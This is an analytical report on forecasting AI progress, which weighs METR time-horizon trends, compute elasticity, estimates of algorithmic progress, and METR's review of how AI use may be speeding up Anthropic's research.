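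### Testing models built with the same algorithms

If F is a power law, then for models that share their algorithms and differ only in training compute, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with slope γ. The slope should be the same for different families of models.

Historical data can't supply this test, because compute and algorithms improved together. An earlier post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates and found a slope of 0.69, the source of the factor of five in its title. As the post points out, some of that slope is due to better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. A second plot with only GPT models gave a slope of 0.51 from four data points.

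Whitfill and colleagues therefore chose two families whose members differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points from several benchmarks, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that the starting levels did not explain (R² = 0.906).

The points flatten out among the largest models, though, which may have to do with how Meta divided its compute. It trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, nearly 16 trillion tokens by the 6 × N × D rule. That is about 2,000 tokens per parameter for the model with 8 billion parameters, but only about 40 for the one with 405 billion. The small model could have reached its loss with far less compute, so comparing raw compute makes the step from small to large look smaller than it was.

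To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate each model's loss and the least compute needed to reach it. With the adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949, but some of the flattening remained.

The elasticity was about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. This agrees fairly well with the trend lines. Ho and Whitfill estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so c is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89.

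There is also a theoretical reason to expect a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a long task as a chain of independent steps, each with probability ε of error. The model gets all n steps right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half at the horizon, when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent therefore doubles the horizon from about 69 steps to 138. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon must rise as a power of compute.

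The mechanism predicts the right shape but a much weaker effect. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under Chinchilla's scaling law a developer needs about 90 times the compute to halve the error rate. Doubling the horizon would then also take about 90 times the compute, but the Llama and Qwen data imply 4.6 times. Either real tasks are not chains of independent steps, or loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes that matter.

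The data behind the 0.454 are also weaker than an R² of 0.949 suggests. For Qwen, Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The method assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as it does on average on METR's own tasks, then finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. A family that spans a wide range of sizes probably has some such models at the ends of the fitted line, where they affect the slope most. For Llama, Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks directly, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight.

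They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families and its results show signs of flattening. Neither family had the kind of reasoning training that later frontier models received. The adjustment for compute-optimality also assumes that frontier developers kept the ratio of tokens to parameters roughly constant, but many now train on far more text per parameter than they used to.

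### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. In this forecast, compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

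This path leads to a forecast of 2033, instead of 2029, for one-month tasks at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the forecast is seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach one month must happen after compute growth slows.

In general, for a milestone that falls after the slowdown begins,

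delay = time left on the old trend × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

where the time left is counted from the start of the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives one year late, and one that was four years away arrives four years late. The published delays imply a sharper drop than that. If growth fell to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone 16 months away would slip by four years and one 28 months away by seven, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues report.

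They also ran a version that accounts for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data by letting γ change with compute instead of fixing it. In the best fit (R² of 0.972), γ falls as compute rises. Each doubling of the horizon then takes more compute than the one before, so a slowdown causes a longer delay. The delay for tasks that take one week grows from two years to seven. They therefore describe their main forecasts as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

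However, a falling γ seems to conflict with the derivation, in which the two steady trends implied that γ was constant. One possible explanation is that the historical trends were never quite straight lines. Another is that newer algorithms improved the largest models more than the small ones, which hid the flattening. In that case A would not be a simple multiplier, and the first equation would need changing.

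Whitfill and colleagues call the OpenAI scenario primarily illustrative and have released a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons. A more accurate compute forecast would still leave uncertainty, because nobody quite knows what a month-long horizon would mean. The tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaborating with others. METR says the trend could look quite different depending on which reasonable way of extending the suite to such work is used.

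### How much of the growth came from algorithms

The model can also be run backwards to estimate algorithmic progress. Rearranging the equation for horizon growth gives

growth rate of A = (growth rate of Y) / γ − growth rate of C

For this calculation, Whitfill and colleagues used every non-Chinese model with both a METR horizon and a compute estimate. They estimated that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year (1.265 in natural logarithms), close to the threefold estimate of Ho and colleagues. Unlike that estimate, theirs includes improvements made after pre-training.

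The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, which looks moderate until one converts it to yearly factors:

e^0.667 ≈ 1.9 and e^3.614 ≈ 37

If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms would account for 48 percent of the growth in effective compute at the central estimate, 32 percent at the bottom of the interval, and 72 percent at the top. The data therefore don't settle whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

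The interval extends so far upward largely because γ is in the denominator. If the true elasticity were half of 0.454, the first term would double, and the entire increase would be attributed to algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about applying an elasticity from Llama and Qwen to other developers' models.

A is also a residual, so it includes any gain that doesn't come from training compute. If a model's horizon gets longer because it reasons for longer before answering or has better tools, that gain counts as algorithmic progress too. The agreement with Ho and colleagues, who measured only pre-training gains, may therefore be partly luck.

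### What steady trends can't show

Any two quantities that grow at constant rates have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. If the number of AI researchers had grown at a constant rate, its growth rate would also have had a constant ratio to that of the time horizon. Compute grew steadily throughout the period the data cover, so nobody has yet seen what happens to the horizon when compute growth falls by half.

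*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* found that horizon correlated better with a model's release date than with its training compute, which surprised the author. One would expect this if something else that improves with time, such as algorithms, matters a great deal. A commenter instead attributed the result to the plot containing mostly frontier models, and suggested that the correlation with compute would plausibly be much stronger across efficiently trained models of all sizes.

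Whitfill and colleagues derive their causal claim from the two equations and use the trends to set the value of c. Their test on Llama and Qwen supports the first equation, because compute varied within those families while the algorithms stayed the same. They did not test the second equation, in which experiment compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress. They acknowledge in a footnote that their results would fit any model with a constant γ equally well.

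In a conference talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) called the economics behind the proportional link "a very contestable but standard assumption". When a listener objected that a new technique might raise capability without more compute, he agreed that another advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could break the forecast. He still considers straight lines on logarithmic charts an underrated forecasting tool. They have held over many orders of magnitude, and he expects them to continue unless the inputs change significantly, as they would in a compute slowdown.

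The result also assumes that training and experiment compute keep fixed shares of the total. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that the formula stays exact without fixed shares if experiment compute is λ/β times as large as training compute, and they find both conditions plausible. But with λ/β at 0.95, the second condition requires a nearly even split. OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024, and the concave forecast also uses a share of one tenth, so the formula does depend on the shares staying fixed.

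A moderate drift in the shares changes the formula's prediction only slightly. If training compute grew fivefold a year and experiment compute 3.5-fold, the horizon would grow about 11 percent faster than the formula predicts. A developer could also soften a slowdown by taking compute from experiments to quadruple its final run's compute once. That would multiply the horizon by 4^0.454, or about 1.9, which is about half a year of progress on the old trend.

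### Leaving out the researchers

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of compute for experiments, rather than the supply of people to devise and run them, limits progress. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research without more hardware, because the growth rate of A can only fall when E is fixed. They acknowledge this and offer their forecasts only for the period before any such explosion.

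In an appendix they add human researchers. Research effort becomes a mixture of experiment compute and labour, L:

E^(1−α) × L^α

They set α to 0.67, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, which gives labour two thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. They calculate that if compute growth halves while hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. (With compute growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, their inputs give 43 percent.) They add that hiring would probably slow too, because the same investment pays for chips and salaries, and the simpler formula would then be accurate.

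Adding labour with a weight of two thirds changes the answer little because staff numbers grew slowly. In the appendix, labour contributed only about a seventh of the growth in time horizon, while compute contributed the rest, directly through training and indirectly through experiments. But if AI systems can do the work of researchers, labour could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

The table shows how much the forecast depends on the second equation. In each row, the horizon was doubling every seven months before compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year.

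| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in horizon growth | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone | 50% | 14 months |
| Experiment compute, and labour growing 1.6-fold a year | 43% | 12 months |
| Experiment compute, and labour growing fourfold a year | 34% | 11 months |
| Neither (algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless) | 26% | 9 months |

A compute slowdown still causes a delay in the last row, because training compute contributes directly to the horizon, but the delay is much shorter than in the first row. The middle rows also assume that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates by Whitfill and Wu that range from easy substitution to none, depending on which compute one counts.

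Whitfill has since worked on a model without the restriction. Cunningham and colleagues, of whom he is one, let AI capability speed up research, and this adds a feedback loop to the second equation. Suppose that a one percent rise in A makes AI systems capable enough to speed up algorithmic research by θ percent. With experiment compute fixed,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(θ−β)

If θ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them, and progress slows as before. If θ is larger, progress accelerates without any more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to cause this acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

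The loop may strengthen during the years that the forecasts cover. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which Becker co-wrote, predicts that AI systems will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. That would shorten the wait for one-month tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives the end of 2028 as a median date for the automation of AI research, which is close to when compute growth slows in OpenAI's projection. If either prediction is right, the proportional model could stop applying before horizons reach one month.

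Becker doubts that automating software research would be enough for runaway progress, because a fixed stock of chips limits the number of productive experiments. He thinks that could change if AI systems also learned to design and manufacture chips, since they could then expand the supply of compute.

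## The view that capability growth has become less dependent on compute

The proportional model holds only if horizons and compute both grow at steady rates. As far as outsiders can tell, compute has grown steadily, but horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this mismatch to argue that AI progress needs less compute than most forecasters had assumed.

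Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons and compute both used to grow three- to fourfold a year. In METR's revised estimates of January 2026, the horizons of recent models grow about tenfold a year, but developers' compute costs did not begin to rise faster at the same time. On this view, the extra growth came essentially "for free". Developers had discovered reasoning training, which improved their models a great deal and used only a fraction of their training compute, and they may discover other methods like it.

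In two years, horizons double 3.4 times on the old trend. If they double every 3.5 months, they double 6.9 times and end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. Reaching that length on the old trend would take another two years.

Some people inside AI companies used to expect human-level AI either soon, while the companies could still afford to multiply their chips every year, or much later, because progress would slow once they couldn't. If a new training method can substitute for extra chips, progress need not slow as much.

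The author is tentative about this conclusion and limits it to the current period. METR tests AI on software tasks, an area developers work especially hard to improve, so the choice of tasks may exaggerate the speed-up. Reasoning training also can't keep growing this fast for much more than a year before it takes up a sizeable share of compute. The author's best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027, unless AI systems sped up research enough to prevent the slowdown.

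### The break in the trend

METR calculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon for three periods, using both its original and revised task suites. The table gives the results in days, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

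The new tasks made the speed-up larger but did not create it, since it appears in both columns. METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent on the revised suite, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which makes the line between them steeper.

Doubling times of 131 and 89 days mean sevenfold and seventeenfold growth per year, and the post's tenfold figure falls between the two. The post presents these doubling times as the trends for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone, but METR's table gives them for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the faster rate has lasted longer than the post implies.

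METR's correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, which has little effect on the growth trend. A 20 percent cut is a third of a doubling, and spread over two years it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 92.

A more serious doubt is whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming this and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

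The best models crossed this easy stretch just when the trend broke. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes in 2023 and that of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at 40 minutes in December 2024. But growth has stayed fast since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, or every 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval. Before the easy stretch, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the horizon doubled about every nine months, based on METR's figures. Fithian's finding probably explains some of the jump in 2024, but not the growth that followed.

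Errors in the human task times seem to matter less. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, even when it rests on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

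The short window is also a problem. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was then perhaps 50 percent faster than before, and Greenblatt had thought that much more reasoning training might produce 8-hour horizons by that point. Five months later, with new models and new tasks, the growth rate seemed to have doubled. A single model can sway such estimates. Lee points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would be no better than Opus 4.5, and at the high end it would be a twelvefold improvement in under three months.

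The break also appears outside METR's data, which makes it more credible. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 percent faster than before. If a 5-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, horizons would have grown about threefold a year before April 2024 and eightfold a year since.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests which kind of curve would have best predicted later results. The analysts fitted eight curves to the results of earlier models only, then compared each curve's predictions for the next six months with what happened. They then added one more result to the data and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The analysts also prepared the data in four ways, one of which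 prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Separate straight lines for older models and reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish its size.

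Scores on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not aimed reasoning training at that kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in the trend.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

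Bengio, Clare and Prunkl make a similar claim in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), without relying on the horizon trend. They say that year's gains came largely without larger training runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5 to 25 percent in less than a year. They take this as a sign that developers still had clever methods left to find.

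The clearest example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could improve results more, and sooner, by adding reasoning training to a smaller model than by paying for another enormous pre-training run.

Epoch AI doesn't expect this to last, because reasoning training can grow without adding much to total compute only while it is a small share of the run. Suppose it takes up 1 percent of a run's compute. A developer can then do ten times as much and increase the total by only 9 percent. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, so Epoch AI expected the training compute of OpenAI's later models to rise again.

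GPT-5 was not a small run by the standards of a few years earlier. ryan_greenblatt counts it among several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and he was struck by how few sudden jumps these had produced. GPT-5 shows that the best model need not come from the largest run, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how well the company could have done with only GPT-4's training compute.

### Better algorithms or a higher elasticity

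Running Whitfill and colleagues' model backwards gives an estimate of algorithmic progress from the speed-up. At their elasticity of 0.454, effective compute must grow each year by the horizon's yearly growth factor raised to the power 2.2 (1/0.454). Dividing this by the yearly growth in training compute gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

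| METR's trend | Horizon, per year | Effective compute, per year | Algorithms, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 (196 days) | 3.6× | 17× | 3.8× |
| since 2023 (131 days) | 6.9× | 71× | 16× |
| since 2024 (89 days) | 17× | 540× | 120× |

The top row agrees with earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, which cluster around a factor of three to four. The bottom row is hard to believe. Progress of 120-fold a year would reduce the compute needed for any given capability 14,400 times in two years. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could have matched its horizon two years later with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a two-hundredth of what GPT-3 took. Sixteenfold progress a year would bring the requirement down to 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, which is still a bold claim but less absurd. The new methods may help only large models, in which case the gain would not appear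 in any small model.

Some of the growth in the last column may also come from longer reasoning rather than from training that takes less compute. Epoch AI notes that developers did more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute for each answer, all within a few months of each other.

But the elasticity of 0.454 may be out of date. Whitfill and colleagues measured it on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which did not have the kind of reasoning training that later models received. If algorithms kept improving 3.8-fold a year, effective compute still grew 17-fold a year, and the elasticity must have risen for horizons to grow faster. It would have to be 0.68 to match the 131-day trend and 1.0 to match the 89-day trend. At an elasticity of 1.0, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon ten times longer, compared with 2.8 times longer at 0.454.

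Such a rise is plausible because reasoning training uses compute directly on long chains of steps, while ordinary text prediction does so only indirectly. *METR Time Horizons* remarks in a footnote that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue all seem to be growing about tenfold a year. It leans towards calling this a coincidence, but allows that horizons may now follow effective compute more closely than before.

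The two explanations imply different effects if compute growth slows. Suppose that growth in training compute falls from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which is half as many doublings, while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The 89-day doubling time would lengthen to 101 days if better algorithms caused the speed-up, and to 121 days if a higher elasticity caused it.

If better algorithms caused the 89-day trend, training compute directly supplies only 24 percent of the horizon's growth on that trend before any slowdown, down from 53 percent on the old trend. This drop in compute's share is what "less dependent on compute" should mean. If a higher elasticity is the cause instead, the share stays at 53 percent and each extra FLOP lengthens the horizon by more than it used to. In that case capability has become more sensitive to compute, which is nearly the opposite of the post's conclusion.

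Researchers can't use METR's trend to distinguish between them, because it shows only the total. They would need a family of reasoning models trained with the same method at several levels of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues had for the older kind of model.

### Compute that nobody measured

The premise that compute growth did not speed up is about spending and the size of training runs. Neither shows how much compute went into reasoning training. A developer could have increased that part a hundredfold while total compute grew at its usual rate. Capability would then have closely followed a kind of compute that outsiders can't see. According to the post, the pace depends largely on how quickly developers are scaling up reinforcement learning, which partly concedes this point.

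In the proportional model, algorithms improve faster only if developers run more experiments, but a surge in experiments is unlikely to have produced reasoning training. With Whitfill and colleagues' figures for OpenAI, the model requires experiment compute to grow 18-fold a year for algorithms to improve 16-fold a year, and about 150-fold for them to improve 120-fold. OpenAI's total compute, including what it used to serve customers, grew about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025. If algorithms really improved so fast, they did so without a matching rise in experiments. This counts against the model's second equation, or at least shows that a lucky discovery can make algorithms improve faster than the equation predicts for a while.

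A more lasting doubt is whether the speed-up extends beyond work that a program can check. Epoch AI found it on three measures that lean towards programming and mathematics. Developers target these fields, and reinforcement learning suits them because a grader can score every attempt automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are too contrived to show much about real jobs. Several of his points come from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other people to work with.

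Witkin's criticism applies more to the length of the horizons than to their growth, since the tasks were just as artificial before 2024. But one item on METR's list is relevant to growth, namely that few of the tasks require a model to use a limited resource efficiently. WeirdML V2 does restrict models in this way, and it is the measure that shows no speed-up. Perhaps developers learned to get more from compute on a certain kind of task, while progress elsewhere continued at about the same rate.

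### Waiting for the slowdown

The forecast of slower growth in 2026 made the argument testable. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared new models with the trend since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was slightly above the trend at 50% success and on it or slightly below at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed two months later, seemed well ahead of the trend. Todd expected METR to find an 80% horizon of around 6 hours for it, compared with 1 hour for Opus 4.6. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows 4 hours, which is still two doublings in two months.

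Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos's jump were an unusually large rise in training compute and chance. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, so he guessed it was about five times larger, though price is a poor guide to size. Compute-optimal training of a model five times larger also takes five times the data, and therefore 25 times the compute. At an elasticity of 0.454, that would make the horizon 4.3 times longer, whereas five times the compute would only double it. If Todd is right, the most impressive result of early 2026 came from an increase in scale.

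METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, still doesn't show the expected slowdown. Faisal, relaying *The Information*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Over that period, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about 13 hours, and doubling every 3.5 months about 34. A 40-hour working week fits the faster trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two models and estimated most of the human times in the new suite.

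OpenAI's own version of the ECI shows no sign of a slowdown either. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since late 2024. If time horizons double with every 5 points, a rise of 16.4 points a year would make them grow almost tenfold annually.

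Results from real work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so their horizon at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. A logistic curve drawn through each month's two points gives 1.5 to 2.3 doublings, or one every three to five months.

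October's curve is flatter than March's, however. Extended to 80 percent success, the curves give a horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points are a weak basis for extending the curves that far, but Naam, using OpenAI's fuller data, also gets about 16 minutes at 80 percent success and finds slow growth. The agents are completing more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Some of the change may also come from researchers giving the agents different work as the models improved.

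METR's new tasks that call for judgement also suggest slower progress, though there are too few of them to provide strong evidence. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. At designing AI evaluations, every model available a year ago was "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above" it, though its designs are still not usable. Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for this progress or compare it with the growth in compute.

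On tasks that a program can check, the faster trend has continued past the date when *METR Time Horizons* predicted it would weaken, though the paper predicted a full return to a seven-month doubling time only for 2027. Developers may still have room to expand reasoning training, since they don't publish its share of their compute. They may also be getting help from their own models. METR's investigators think AI-assisted research explains most of a further speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If Imas and Garicano are right, the premise that spending growth did not speed up no longer holds for Anthropic.

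## The view that AI research labour now drives the growth

The best evidence that AI systems now speed up AI research comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained most of the speedup.

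METR had not expected this speed-up. It argues in its report (translated into German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies much the same. If capability sped up while the growth of compute did not, something else must have grown faster, and METR thinks it was research work done with AI.

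However, the finding is about the change in the pace of progress. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout and may contribute as much to progress now as it did before.

### What METR could see

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the blogger thezvi quotes their account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). The METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on algorithmic efficiency, compute for each kind of training, spending on AI agents and staff numbers. They also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Two Anthropic researchers met them frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

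In exchange, Anthropic could black out anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

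METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and METR's staff still disagree about it. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

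### Comparing two slopes

The main figure that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which covers about 300 models, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for a speed-up, Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one shows how much faster the scores have risen since that date.

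METR put the break in the trend in October 2025 and found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, the later line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier line must have risen by about 15. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to make the progress of the past twelve months.

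The ratio depends heavily on where the break is. In the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest model, a break at Claude Opus 4.6 gave slopes of 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. The second slope then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. METR's line is based on more models, so its ratio is less sensitive to any one of them.

METR's own judgement is less precise than the statistics. It thinks the true speed-up is around 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval reflects how much the scores scatter around the lines and doesn't account for doubts about the index. For example, dprkay suggests that indices of this kind may tend to produce straight lines, because people write harder benchmarks in response to better models and developers train models in response to the benchmarks.

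### What the unreleased models add

As thezvi concedes, Anthropic's public models alone can also be explained by a single large step up at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Testing this requires models that came after Mythos Preview. They should lie on a line parallel to the old trend if there was only a step, and move further and further away from that trend if the slope changed. With slopes of 15 and 29 points a year, the two predictions differ by 7 points after six months.

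METR had scores for three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores fit the steeper line much better than a single step. They also raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, so the new models matter mainly because they show progress stayed fast after Mythos Preview.

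The chart may show fewer independent results than it has points. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pre-trained model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

### Why METR credits AI

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Part of the case is that other explanations seem too weak. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which it could check against internal figures that outsiders don't have.

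Anthropic could still have expanded experiment compute or staff faster than before without any change in the growth of training compute. It also had more money to do so. The combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd calculated an annual rate of eightfold for the first months of 2026. Imas and Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to this kind of growth in inputs.

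Some of Anthropic's researchers lean the same way. Of the 11 METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic blacked it out. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's contribution has grown since then.

This order of events is plausible because a model can only help to build its successors. New models take months to train, and researchers need time to learn how to use them well. dprkay guesses that an improvement in pre-training takes three to six months to show up in results. A speed-up that began in October 2025 can't have come from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, or from Mythos Preview. dprkay thinks Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached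 twice the old pace.

### How much AI helps the researchers

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

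Even if the polls were accurate, they would be compatible with a much smaller speed-up overall. Suppose that AI makes 55 percent of research work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The time needed for the whole falls to

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so research goes only twice as fast. Most of the remaining time goes on the work that AI doesn't help with, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

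Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

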